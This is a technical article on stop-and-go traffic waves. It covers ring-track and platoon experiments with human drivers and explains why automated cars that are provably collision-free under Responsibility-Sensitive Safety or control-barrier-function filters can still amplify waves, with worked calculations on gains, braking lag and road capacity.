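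The researchers varied how steeply the automated car's desired speed rose with its gap. The desired speed was zero at 5 metres and reached 30 m/s at 55, 42.5 or 35 metres, so the slope V′ was 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 per second. In each run, the last driver tapped the brake twice:

| Slope V′ (per second) | First tap | Second tap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | died out | died out, more slowly |
| 0.8 | died out | slightly harder, grew into a lasting oscillation |
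| 1.0 | set off an oscillation | set off an oscillation |

The middle row is the most direct evidence of bistability in real cars among these experiments. The drivers, controller and ring length stayed the same, but the outcome changed with the braking force. At the steepest setting, traffic sometimes returned to steady flow between disturbances. Szaksz and colleagues also interpret this as bistability, with a lower threshold.

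The experiment is a limited test of human traffic because one car in three was automated and its settings decided the outcome. The threshold therefore applies to that mixture, not to human drivers alone. People's responses also vary from tap to tap, and a moment's inattention could have had the same effect as slightly harder braking. Szaksz and colleagues show one run of about 100 seconds for each setting. They regard the gentlest setting as stable against disturbances of any size, but two taps are not enough to establish that.

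Their model predicts the same pattern, with a bistable range for three cars and a wider one for six, although its oscillation takes about 12 seconds per cycle and the measured one took about 8. In a further run, the automated car kept the steepest setting but also responded to the middle car's speed, as though that car were two ahead of it round the ring. Both disturbances then died out.

### Curves, instructions and a missing second lane

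Some doubts about the circuit experiments concern the track's curve. A car travelling at 40 km/h on the 230-metre circular lane has a sideways acceleration of about 3.4 m/s², just under the comfort limit of 3.5 m/s² given by Szaksz and colleagues. The curve may therefore have limited the speed of cars leaving the jam, and steering may have distracted the drivers.

*A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* tests this objection. Twelve cars drove in line, the first at a steady 20 km/h, for about nine minutes on a test track with long straights and then for about nine more on a 251-metre circle. The study found no significant difference between the circle and the straights in how much speeds and accelerations varied, and concluded that the two were equivalent. That conclusion is too strong. The study used a 1 per cent significance threshold, and its p-values of 0.039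 for speed and 0.022 for acceleration would both be significant at the usual 5 per cent.

However, the direction of the difference favours the circuit experiments. Ten of the twelve cars varied more in speed on the straight than on the circle, and the last car's speed had a standard deviation of 1.29 m/s on the straight and 1.07 m/s on the circle. If the bend had any effect at this speed, it slightly reduced the variation.

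The instructions are a more serious concern. If the cars on the first circuit were about 4 metres long, 22 of them at 30 km/h had a gap of only 0.8 seconds between them, below the 1 to 2 seconds that drivers usually like. Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge that the speed was high for the spacing and say they needed it to make the flow unstable. They add that the task would have been easier on a longer circuit. The drivers were trying to go faster than they might have chosen at that gap, and the cautious first day in the dome suggests that this matters.

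Large swings in speed do not seem to require pressure to keep up, though. The comparison study looked at a Chinese platoon, whose drivers were told to drive normally, and American circuit runs with one automated car, in which drivers were told to emphasize catching up. Speeds varied by similar amounts in both. The American drivers generally kept shorter gaps, and their accelerations varied much more, so the instruction made the oscillations quicker and harsher without making them clearly larger.

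The virtual ring produced oscillations at up to 90 km/h, which weakens the objection that these jams form only at low speed, although it used only three cars. The shortage of runs remains a problem. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2024), a study of motorway data, lists only four ring-track experiments with real cars, two in Japan and one each in the United States and China.

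All the circuits had a single lane. This makes the cause of a jam clearer but excludes lane changes, which matter on motorways. A car that changes lanes can start a wave by cutting in, or make room by leaving. A single-lane circuit cannot show whether lane changes would, on balance, produce more jams or fewer.

### Platoons on an open road

In a platoon on an open road, unlike on a ring, what happens at the back cannot affect the leader. In January 2013, a Chinese team sent 25 cars along a 3.2-kilometre stretch of suburban avenue in Hefei that had no traffic lights. *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2014) reports that the leader held a steady speed in each run, between about 7 and 50 km/h across the runs analysed. The other drivers drove normally but did not overtake. Satellite receivers recorded each car's position and speed ten times a second.

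Some cars near the back occasionally came to a complete stop when the leader drove at about 15 km/h. Speeds near the back fluctuated by more than 20 km/h when the leader drove faster. A slow leader acts as a moving bottleneck by keeping the cars behind it bunched, much as the fixed length of a ring does, but its steady speed cannot by itself explain why some of those cars stopped.

In the 25-car experiment, the spread of speeds along the line did not follow the upward-bending curve that instability alone predicts. Jiang and colleagues simulated the experiment with four standard models, including the optimal velocity model and the Intelligent Driver Model. All four produced the upward bend, even though the simulations included a small random term in each driver's acceleration. The measured curve was roughly straight behind slow leaders and bent downwards behind faster ones. *On some experimental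 features of car-following behavior and how to model them* (2015) notes that any such curve must flatten in a long enough platoon, because speeds have physical limits. Flattening near the back is therefore weak evidence against the standard models, and the shape of the curve near the front matters more.

The gaps were also hard to reconcile with these models. In one run, the second car followed the leader at about 25 km/h, at first around 15 metres behind. Late in the run the gap grew to more than 30 metres, although the speed hardly changed. At about 41 km/h, the same car's gap varied between 15 and 40 metres. A driver with a single desired speed for each gap would not do this. Jiang and colleagues suggest that drivers either ignore changes in the gap while the speeds match or keep changing the gap they want.

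When they altered the Intelligent Driver Model so that each driver randomly picked a new desired time headway between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds, on average about every seven seconds, its results agreed well with the measurements. Sugiyama and colleagues attribute the jam in their ring experiment to the instability of uniform flow, but random changes in drivers' preferred gaps might also produce one, and the formation of a jam does not by itself show which explanation is right. The platoon experiment did not test faster traffic, because the avenue was too short for long runs above 50 km/h.

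### How many real jams begin this way

Under both explanations, jams can form without a bottleneck, and the circuit experiments are convincing evidence of this. Jams formed on a flat, uniform lane with no junctions, and one came back after a slow driver had cleared it. Circuit experiments cannot show how often jams on real roads begin without a bottleneck.

According to Helbing's *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems* (2001), aerial photographs taken by the engineer Joseph Treiterer in the 1960s and 1970s show jams forming with no accident or bottleneck in view. Jiang and colleagues report that some traffic engineers are sceptical, arguing that such a jam seems to have no cause only because nobody has looked far enough for one.

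Footage from better cameras gives the sceptics some support. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) describes a camera system that covers about four miles of an American freeway and can reveal causes that other sensors miss, such as debris on the road. The three main events the paper examines, from two morning rush hours, were all bottlenecks caused by incidents. But the researchers picked those events, so the sample does not show what share of jams has such a cause.

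*Empirical Features of Spontaneous and Induced Traffic Breakdowns in Free Flow* (2015) also links jams to bottlenecks. It used German road-detector data from 1996 to 2014 and found that traffic at a bottleneck usually breaks down when a group of slower vehicles reaches a spot where speeds are already disturbed. The study looked only at breakdowns at bottlenecks, so it does not show how many jams start elsewhere.

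A bottleneck and unstable driving can cause a jam together. Fukui and colleagues wrote that motorway jams usually form upstream of a bottleneck, because it crowds the cars behind it until their small speed changes begin to grow. On this view, the bottleneck creates the density that the experimenters set by hand on the circuit, and it causes no jam if traffic is too light. Many jams would then have both causes, so counting each jam under only one would be misleading.

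The largest data set that Ji and colleagues list covers 47 hours of traffic on 6.75 kilometres of the same American freeway. When they counted any region slower than 15 mph (24 km/h) as a wave, the points where cars slowed down moved backwards at an average of 19 to 21 km/h, depending on the lane, which is about as fast as the jam on the first circuit. The points where cars sped up again moved a little more slowly, so the waves lengthened as they travelled, whereas the jam on the circuit kept its size, as expected with a fixed number of cars. Freeway waves also split and merged, sometimes several times over a few miles. Ji and colleagues conclude that the data are still insufficient for statistical reasoning about how waves begin.

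## Why a provably collision-free car can still amplify waves

An automated car can be proven never to hit the car ahead and still respond to each change in that car's speed with a slightly larger change of its own. Engineers have two main ways to construct such a proof. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a formula for the gap a car must keep, with a rule for what it must do when the gap is too short. Control barrier functions are used to build a safety filter, which is software that overrides a controller's command only when the command would take the car out of a defined set of safe states.

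### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) because it doubted that test driving could ever show that an automated car was safe enough. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours. If the public wanted automated cars to be a thousand times safer, test driving would have to cover about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, to show that they were, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. In September 2026, Waymo reported 270 million miles, less than 1 per cent of the 30 billion.

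RSS guarantees that a car will not cause a crash, as long as other road users behave within reasonable limits. The car can still be hit. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, it has no escape if its neighbours steer into it. In a single lane, the guarantee means that the car never rear-ends the car ahead.

The formula starts from the worst case within those limits. The car ahead brakes as hard as the proof assumes it might, at a rate c. The follower needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and it may be accelerating at a rate a until then. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. If v is the follower's speed and u the speed of the car ahead, the shortest safe gap is

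vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, and the last is the distance the car ahead covers while stopping.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the subject, gives example values of 2 m/s² for a, 4 for b and 8 for c, with a response time of 0.3 seconds. With a slower response time of 1 second, two cars at 90 km/h need a gap of 78 metres. Cars A to D in the first example had gaps of 37.5 metres. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the car ahead may brake twice as hard as the follower. If both braked at 8 m/s², the safe gap would be 32.5 metres.

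When the gap becomes shorter than the formula allows, the follower must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. Then it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

The proof that this prevents collisions has two steps. The first covers a single episode of braking. The follower brakes less hard than the car ahead, so once it is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped. The gap is therefore shortest either at the start or when both cars are at rest, and the formula keeps it above zero in both cases. The second step is an induction over time. A car that starts with a safe gap cannot hit anything until the gap becomes unsafe, which is when the proper response begins. The response ends, without a collision,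 with either a safe gap or the follower at rest. The same argument then applies to every later episode. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a proof of this result in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems that move continuously and make discrete decisions.

### Control barrier functions and the safety filter

A control barrier function measures how far a car is from breaking a safety rule. Molnar, Orosz and Ames (2023), in *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control*, use several rules for car-following. The strictest requires a gap h of at least 1 metre plus the distance the car covers in 1.67 seconds. The margin is then

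margin = 0.6 (h − 1) − v

where 0.6 is 1/1.67. It is the speed, in metres per second, that the car could add without breaking the rule. The safe set consists of all the states in which the margin is zero or more.

A theorem published by Mitio Nagumo in 1942 implies that a car that starts in the safe set stays there if its margin is never falling at the boundary, where the margin is zero. An engineer can use this to check a finished controller, but it gives no guidance on what to do before the car reaches the boundary. Control barrier functions provide that guidance through a stricter condition, which limits how fast the margin may fall everywhere in the safe set. In the simplest version, a margin of 2 m/s may shrink by at most 2 m/s per second, and a margin of 0.1 m/s by at most 0.1 m/s per second, so the margin can approach zero but cannot fall below it.

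Since the margin depends on the car's own speed, this condition limits its acceleration:

greatest safe acceleration = 0.6 (u − v) + margin

The safety filter compares this limit with the controller's command and sends the lower of the two to the engine and brakes. The proof does not depend on the controller, which may be a simple formula or a neural network. Engineers have tested such a filter on a full-size truck.

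The guarantee holds even if the car ahead stops instantly. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s with no margin left when this happens, the filter applies the brakes at 9 m/s², easing off as the car slows, and the car stops 1 metre short of the one ahead. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (Jin, 2025) gives about 9 m/s² as emergency braking on a dry road, so a real car could just manage this if its brakes responded at once.

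### Safety carries over from car to car

RSS assumes only that the car ahead never brakes harder than c and never reverses. In a line of cars that all follow RSS, the safety proof for each car therefore relies on the brakes of the car directly ahead, not on the number of cars in the line. If every pair of neighbours starts with a safe gap, no car ever hits another. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) extends this induction to lines in which a car may swerve out of the lane instead of braking. Each car then also needs enough room to stop for the vehicle two ahead, in case the one between them moves out of the way.

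A provably collision-free car can still amplify waves because safety only requires the speeds and gap of two cars to stay inside the safe set at each moment, even if just barely. Smoothness depends on how much each car amplifies a disturbance. This amplification multiplies from car to car, so a factor just above 1 can turn a small disturbance into a large one if the line is long. Neither RSS nor the safety filter requires the factor to be at most 1.

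Suppose an automated car brakes to a complete stop whenever the car ahead touches its brakes, but never brakes harder than 8 m/s². This car obeys RSS, which limits how fast a follower may go but never requires it to keep moving. If the first car in a line of these cars braked to slow down by 5 km/h, the second would stop completely, and the proof that they can't collide would still hold. No manufacturer would sell this car, but one that overreacts less can still have the same fault to a smaller degree.

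### A filtered car that makes waves

Molnar and colleagues provide the settings for a realistic example. Their controller has the same form as the optimal velocity model, in which the gain A sets the response to the desired speed V(h) and the gain B sets the response to relative speed. The desired speed is zero at a standstill distance of 5 metres and rises by 0.6 m/s for each extra metre until it reaches the limit of 15 m/s (54 km/h). With A at 0.4 and B at 0.3 per second, the car gets too close when the car ahead makes an emergency stop. Molnar and colleagues use these gains to show how the filter makes an unsafe controller safe, so that the car provably keeps to the headway rule. The calculation that follows uses only their formulas and the stability conditions for the optimal velocity model, but it is not theirs.

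In steady traffic, the car drives at 0.6 (h − 5), which keeps it 4 metres further back than the rule requires. Its margin is therefore 0.6 × 4, or 2.4 m/s, at any speed. The controller commands zero acceleration and the filter would allow up to 2.4 m/s², so the filter does nothing. Small changes in speed don't trigger it either, so the filtered car responds to small disturbances exactly as the unfiltered one does.

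That response is unstable because A + 2B is 1.0, and string stability requires it to be at least 2V′, which is 1.2. Each car therefore enlarges every swing with a period longer than about 22 seconds. Swings with a period of about 32 seconds grow the most, by 1.3 per cent per car, and double every 52 cars. On a ring road, steady flow is stable with up to 11 of these cars and unstable with 12 or more. With 22 cars, as on the first Japanese circuit, a small disturbance would double about every two minutes.

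The filter would rarely act, even once the wave is large. If the car is going at the speed its controller wants for the gap, the filter acts only when the car is closing on the one ahead at more than 8 m/s. For that to happen in a regular wave with a period of 32 seconds, the speed of the car ahead would have to swing 9.7 m/s above and below its average. Since speeds can only lie between 0 and 15 m/s, they can swing by at most 7.5 m/s. A regular wave with that period could therefore grow until cars were stopping without the filter ever acting. Speeds change more abruptly at the edges of a fully grown jam, and the filter might act there.

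The waves come not from the filter but from ordinary driving inside the safe set, which the proof leaves to the controller. The formula for the greatest safe acceleration has the same form as the controller, with a standstill distance of 1 metre, A equal to 1 and B equal to 0.6. These gains make A + 2B equal to 2.2, well above 1.2, so a car that always drove at the filter's limit would damp waves.

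The example shows that a proof of safety does not imply string stability. How often real filtered cars amplify waves depends on the controllers that manufacturers choose.

### When safe gains are also smooth

An engineer can also do without a filter and choose gains that keep the car within the rule unaided. To help with the choice, Molnar and colleagues draw two charts of A against B. The stability chart marks the gains that make the car string stable, and the safety chart marks those with which it provably keeps to the headway rule. The second region has the shape of a V with its tip at B = 0.6, and it becomes narrower as the top speed rises. With A fixed at 0.4, their formulas give these results:

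| B (per second) | A + 2B (needs 1.2) | Small swings | Top speed at which the car keeps to the rule without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | grow | 3.2 m/s (12 km/h) |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | do not grow | 4.8 m/s (17 km/h) |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | shrink | 9.6 m/s (35 km/h) |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | shrink | no limit |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | shrink | 3.2 m/s (12 km/h) |

Without a filter, the gains from the example are safe only in traffic that never exceeds 12 km/h. A car with a B of 0.9 breaks the rule for a different reason. It responds so strongly to a faster car ahead that it speeds up before the gap is large enough for its new speed.

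The table also suggests that safety and smoothness are related. In this example, any gains that keep the car within the rule at speeds up to at least 4.8 m/s also make it string stable, whatever the value of A. Only a car built for very slow traffic could pass the safety test unaided and still amplify small swings. Both properties need a strong response to relative speed, because a car that slows promptly when it starts closing on the car ahead keeps its headway and avoids having to brake harder later.

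The exception at low speeds occurs because the 4 metres between the standstill distance and the safe distance allow a sluggish response. Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis (2026), in *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees*, analyse a controller without this extra distance. Their safety condition requires B to be at least 1/T₀, where T₀ is the time headway the controller aims for. V′ is also 1/T₀, so 2B is at least 2V′, and any positive A makes the car string stable. They show that the car also meets a second test, which requires the follower's largest change in speed not to exceed the leader's, whatever the shape of the disturbance.

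For plain controllers of this kind, then, safety implies smoothness, which is the best reason to expect that well-designed automated cars will not make waves. But the result depends on the controller obeying a strict headway rule on its own in every state. It does not cover a comfortable or efficient controller that is made safe by adding a filter. It also assumes that the car carries out commands at once. If the brakes or engine respond slowly, the condition cannot hold at short headways.

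Gains that pass the string-stability test do not always meet the safety condition. Theodosis and colleagues give the example of a headway of 1 second, an A of 2 and a B of 0.1, which passes the test for regular swings but fails the safety condition because that requires a B of at least 1. *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger, 2026) gives a more practical reason. A line of cars may damp small speed changes well, but when the leader brakes hard, the controllers may command more force than the brakes can supply.

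Trakas and colleagues designed a controller that they proved to be both collision-free and string stable, with limits on braking and engine force. It uses only the car's own measurements of speed and distance. Their version of string stability is a little weaker than the usual one, because it lets each car's speed go outside the range of speeds of the car ahead by up to a fixed amount. If every car used the full allowance, the deviations would add up along the line. In simulations with up to 100 followers, however, the largest deviation from the leader's speed hardly changed as the line grew longer.

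### What long safe gaps cost

A manufacturer could avoid many of these problems by making its cars keep very long gaps, but fewer cars would then fit on the road. On the first Japanese circuit, the gap was about 6 metres and the drivers began at about 30 km/h. With a response time of 1 second and Hasuo's other values, RSS allows only 2.7 m/s at that gap, or just under 10 km/h. With the response time of 0.3 seconds that Hasuo quotes, the limit is 6.7 m/s (24 km/h), so the loss of road capacity depends largely on how quickly the car can react.

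The gaps that RSS requires also greatly reduce traffic flow at motorway speed. If 5-metre cars drive at 90 km/h with the 78-metre gaps required for a 1-second response time, about 1,080 pass each hour, compared with about 2,100 in the example of cars A to D, where the gaps are 37.5 metres. A fleet that halved the flow of a busy road would create queues behind it even if it damped every wave.

Pooladsanj, Savla and Ioannou (2021), in *Vehicle Following On A Ring Road Under Safety Constraints*, work out this trade-off for automated cars that keep a safe time headway on a ring. They prove that suitable gains make errors shrink as they pass back through the cars, so their traffic is smooth as well as safe. Up to a critical number of cars, everyone can drive at the speed limit. Beyond that number, the cars spread out evenly and settle at a speed of

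(length of road per car − standstill gap − car length) / time headway

On the 230-metre circuit, with 4-metre cars, a standstill gap of 2 metres and a headway of 1.5 seconds, 12 cars could drive at 30 km/h, but 22 would settle at 11 km/h. The 22 cars would have no phantom jam, but they would move at about a third of the speed the drivers in the experiment were aiming for. Pooladsanj and colleagues add that cars that exchange their braking limits by radio could use shorter headways, which would raise both the critical number of cars and the speed of traffic above that number.

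Long gaps reduce the road's capacity but help stability. A controller that aimed slightly beyond the RSS gap would raise its desired speed by about 0.54 m/s for each extra metre of gap at 2.7 m/s, but by only 0.22 m/s at 25 m/s, because the required gap grows faster at higher speeds. The gains from the unstable example, for which A + 2B is 1.0, are string stable wherever this increase is below 0.5 m/s per metre, so with this spacing they would damp small swings at any speed above 4 m/s (14 km/h).

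The safe gap also depends on how cautious the assumptions are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that with no limit on how hard the car ahead might brake, the follower would have to treat every car as if it were standing still. In the 90 km/h example, this would increase the gap from 78 to 117 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), from the chipmaker Intel, makes the same point using the example of a car ahead that can brake as hard as a racing car. It concludes that a car which guarded against such braking would worsen traffic flow and annoy other drivers. Both papers therefore treat the braking limit as a choice for society, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set it.

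Mobileye has also proposed a gentler version of RSS for cars with human drivers. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) describes a system that brakes gradually as soon as the gap becomes unsafe. It is meant to prevent almost all rear-end crashes without slowing traffic. Existing emergency braking typically waits until a collision is one or two seconds away at the present closing speed. At 36 km/h, a car closing in at 1 centimetre per second could come within 2 centimetres of the one ahead before the system reacted. The inductive proof still applies to the gradual system, but the safe gap must be longer for the same final braking force because the brakes take time to reach it. Mild braking should disturb the cars behind less than an emergency stop would, but whether a wave grows still depends on how the driver or controller behaves the rest of the time.

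### Collision-free traffic models that form jams

Traffic researchers built safety rules into car-following models long before anyone used such rules to certify automated cars. The simplest is Newell's model, in which each car below the speed limit repeats the path of the car ahead a fixed time later and a fixed distance further back. Jin proves that these cars never collide or reverse, although the model lets them change speed instantly. Because each follower copies its leader exactly, the amplification per car is 1, so a wave neither grows nor shrinks.

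P. G. Gipps's 1981 model is closer to RSS. Each driver goes as fast as possible while still able to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly. In *An analysis of Gipps's car-following model of highway traffic*, Wilson (2001) found that uniform flow in this model is stable in some conditions and unstable in others, so drivers who always leave room to stop can still amplify each other's speed changes.

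However, Gipps's original rule does not quite exclude collisions. It requires a positive gap only once both cars have stopped, and *Resolving Collisions for the Gipps Car-Following Model* (2019) describes cases in which they can touch before then. Requiring a positive gap throughout the imagined braking removes those cases. RSS avoids the problem by assuming that the car ahead brakes harder than the follower, so the proof only has to check the gap at the start and the end.

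The Krauss model, a variant of Gipps's, gives a clearer example of jams without collisions. At each step, a driver takes the lowest of three speeds: the speed limit, the speed the car can reach by accelerating, and the highest speed from which it could stop safely behind the car ahead. The model then subtracts a random amount to represent imperfect driving. Jost and Nagel (2002), in *Probabilistic Traffic Flow Breakdown In Stochastic Car Following Models*, report a proof that the model without this random step is crash-free, and they never saw two cars come closer than the minimum distance when the step was included.

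Jost and Nagel ran the model on a simulated ring. At intermediate densities and with moderate randomness, the cars gathered into jams that moved backwards, with fast traffic in between. At one level of randomness, the ring ended up with about 1.8 jams on average, whether the cars started evenly spaced or packed into one big jam. With more randomness, it ended up with more than 20 small jams. Traffic could also flow smoothly for a long time and then break down without any change in density.

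These jams come partly from noise, so they do not settle the dispute over whether instability or random error is the main cause of real jams. They do show why a safety-based speed limit cannot prevent either. The random step only slows drivers below the safe speed, and a maximum speed has no effect on a driver already below it.

### A filter on a controller designed to calm traffic

The worked example suggests a remedy, which is to use a filter that leaves ordinary driving alone, including driving that is already good. *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and Molnar, 2023) applies this idea to one automated car with a human driver ahead of it and several behind. The car receives the followers' speeds and positions by radio.

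The design has three layers. At the top, a traffic operator can set the speed and spacing at which traffic should settle. In the middle, a controller chooses the automated car's acceleration from its own speed and gap, the speed of the car ahead, and the speeds and gaps of the cars behind. At the bottom, a safety filter changes that acceleration only as much as needed to keep the gaps safe.

Yu and colleagues choose the gains of the middle layer for head-to-tail string stability, meaning that the last car's speed swings less than the first car's at every frequency. The human drivers in between may still amplify the swings. If five of them each enlarged a swing by 3 per cent, as the typical driver with a delay did in the earlier calculation, it would grow by 16 per cent. To compensate, an automated car in front that ignored them would have to reduce the swing by at least 14 per cent. By responding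 to its followers as well, the car can influence the swing as it passes through them. In simulations, some of them with recorded trajectories for the car at the front, the combined design kept traffic string stable and the automated car's gap safe.

The stability result applies only while the filter is inactive. In a large disturbance the filter overrides the controller, and the two layers may interfere with each other. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026), which covers linear control systems in general, describes a system that is stable with the filter either on or off but diverges because it keeps switching between the two. The paper proposes designing a controller that is safe by itself, so that the filter never activates. For a car that keeps a time headway, this means choosing gains like those with a B of 0.6 in the table.

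Yu and colleagues also try to protect the human drivers behind the automated car, which neither RSS nor an ordinary safety filter does. These two goals can conflict. If the car ahead brakes while a follower is approaching fast, the automated car would have to slow down to protect its own gap and speed up to protect the follower's. To avoid this conflict, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left out of RSS any duty to speed up, which would have made each car's proof depend on all the others. Yu and colleagues keep the automated car's own gap as a hard constraint and make the followers' gaps soft constraints, which the filter relaxes only when it can't satisfy them all.

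## What stop-and-go waves do to the assumptions of a safety proof

A proof that an automated car will never hit the car ahead holds only if the speed difference between the two cars and the braking of the car ahead stay below certain limits. The automated car must also start with a safe gap, measure the gap and speeds correctly, and have strong brakes that respond quickly. In steady traffic, a car meets these conditions easily. In a growing wave, speed differences and braking increase from car to car, so a condition that holds for the tenth car in a line may fail for the fiftieth.

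### How far a wave can grow

Suppose each car amplifies the swing in speed by a factor of 1.05, and the first driver's braking peaks at a gentle 0.5 m/s². In linear theory, peak braking grows by the same factor, so it reaches 4 m/s² after about 43 cars. After 57 cars it reaches 8 m/s², the maximum braking for the car ahead in Hasuo's example values for RSS. If the factor is 1.03, as for the typical human driver with a delay, peak braking reaches 4 m/s² after about 70 cars.

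Real waves stop growing because speeds have limits. In a regular wave with a period of 11 seconds, if braking peaks at 4 m/s², speed swings 7 m/s (25 km/h) above and below its average. A peak of 8 m/s² would require a swing of 50 km/h each way. If traffic averages 30 km/h, speeds can fall only 30 km/h below the average before cars stop, which limits peak braking in such a wave to about 4.8 m/s². Brakes and engines also limit how large the waves can get.

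Zheng, Ahn and Monsere (2010), in *Impact of traffic oscillations on freeway crash occurrences*, measured waves along 19 kilometres of the I-5 freeway in Portland, Oregon. The average size of the speed swings changed little from one detector to the next, as it would if the waves had stopped growing. But they smoothed their data over one minute, which would hide an 11-second swing.

A regular wave in slow traffic should therefore not make cars brake harder than an assumed limit of 8 m/s². It could make them exceed a limit of 4 m/s², which a manufacturer might choose in order to shorten the gaps between cars. Cars at the abrupt rear edge of a fully grown jam may also brake harder than this calculation suggests.

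### Speed differences and the critical lag

Chen, Orosz and Molnar (2024), in *Safe and Stable Connected Cruise Control for Connected Automated Vehicles*, calculated which gains keep a car safe without a filter when its engine and brakes respond late. They used the same headway rule and the same slope of 0.6 per second as in the example of the filtered car. In their model, a lag of 0.15 seconds means that the car has made about 63 per cent of a commanded change in acceleration after 0.15 seconds. With that lag, an A of 0.6 per second and a car ahead that brakes at up to 7 m/s², their formulas give these results:

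| Largest speed difference assumed | Values of B that are provably safe (per second) |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.38 to 0.71 |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 0.47 to 0.63 |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 0.49 to 0.60 |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 0.51 to 0.58 |

The range narrows because an error in B matters more when the speed difference is larger. If the speed difference had no limit, only one value of B, about 0.55, would remain.

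A stop-and-go wave can push the speed difference between two cars past a limit that an engineer chose for smooth traffic. If a car with a B of 0.53 follows an 11-second wave, the speed difference peaks at 0.73 times the speed swing of the car ahead. Once braking reaches 4 m/s², that peak is just over 5 m/s, and a proof that assumed at most 5 m/s no longer applies. A limit of 15 m/s would hold for any regular wave of this period on an ordinary road, because speeds would have to swing between zero and almost 150 km/h to exceed it.

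A longer lag narrows the safe range of A from both ends. The car must respond strongly enough to the gap to make up for the distance it loses while its brakes build up force. But if it responds too strongly through slow brakes, it overshoots. With the best choice of B, A can lie between 0.26 and 1.38 per second at a lag of 0.15 seconds, but only between 0.44 and 0.72 at 0.25 seconds. At about 0.3 seconds the range shrinks to a single point, and beyond this critical lag no gains pass the test. For these settings, the critical lag in seconds is

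1 / (0.6 + 2√(c/4))

where c is the hardest braking assumed for the car ahead, and 4 is the number of metres between the controller's standstill distance and the rule's. With c at 7 m/s², the critical lag is 0.31 seconds. It rises to 0.38 if the car ahead never brakes harder than 4 m/s², and falls to 0.27 if it may brake at 10 m/s². An engineer who allows for harder braking ahead therefore needs a car that responds faster, or one that stops further back. The test is stricter than it needs to be, so a car that fails it may still never break the headway rule, but the proof does not establish this.

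### What a filter can still do

A safety filter can keep the car within the headway rule beyond the critical lag because it does not have to rely on one fixed set of gains. Chen and colleagues designed a filter that accounts for the lag and tested it in simulation with lags of up to 1 second. The car stayed in the safe set even with gains that were unsafe without the filter. In runs with a 0.6-second lag, the cars ahead followed speeds recorded from real drivers.

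The filter acted more often when traffic was speeding up than when it was slowing down. The controller also responded to radio signals from a car further ahead, so its own car began to accelerate before the one directly in front did, and the filter had to hold it back. With a lag of 1 second, the car braked later and harder than a car without a lag, and its speed dipped further. The filter kept the car safe, but the driver behind faced a larger disturbance.

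The main gap in this result is that the simulation doesn't limit how hard the car can brake. Chen and colleagues argue that well-tuned controllers avoid excessive commands, but they describe safe control with braking limits as an open problem. At the edge of the safe set, their headway rule requires braking (in m/s²) of 0.6 times the closing speed (in m/s). A car that can brake at 7 m/s² can therefore follow the rule there only up to a closing speed of 11.7 m/s (42 km/h). If a slippery road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the limit falls to 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). A longer lag makes this worse, because the filter must then command a more extreme value to change the acceleration equally fast.

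Zhou, Yan and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include a braking limit in their filter, but note that this limit may conflict with the safety rule, leaving no command that satisfies both. To prevent this, they add a constraint that slows the car early, before its closing speed exceeds the maximum its brakes can handle. Once the closing speed reaches that maximum, the car must brake at least as hard as the car ahead, so the method still needs brakes as strong as that car's and a good estimate of how hard that car is braking.

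### Worn brakes, slow computers and wrong measurements

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what information about the real world RSS requires. Overheated, wet or worn brakes can make a car stop less well than its safety proof assumes. A stop-and-go wave makes the car brake repeatedly, but a stop from 40 km/h produces only a ninth of the heat of a stop from 120 km/h, so overheating is a greater danger on a long descent than in an ordinary jam.

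The safe gap grows sharply as the follower's braking gets weaker. Koopman and colleagues consider two cars at 90 km/h, with a response time of half a second and a car ahead that can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²). The safe gap is 40.5 metres if the follower can count on braking at 0.6 g, 70 metres at 0.4 g and 695 metres at 0.05 g, which might be all it can manage on ice. If a manufacturer always assumed ice, its cars would leave such long gaps that people wouldn't want to use them.

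A car's response time can also vary during a journey. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) consider cars that send some of their computing to a server by radio, which is slower than computing on board. With Hasuo's values, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 4 metres to the safe gap at 90 km/h. Dehler and colleagues let a car use the server only while its gap is long enough for the slower response, and prepare the on-board computer to take over when the gap is too short. Gaps repeatedly open and close in a wave, so such a car might have to switch back and forth between the two.

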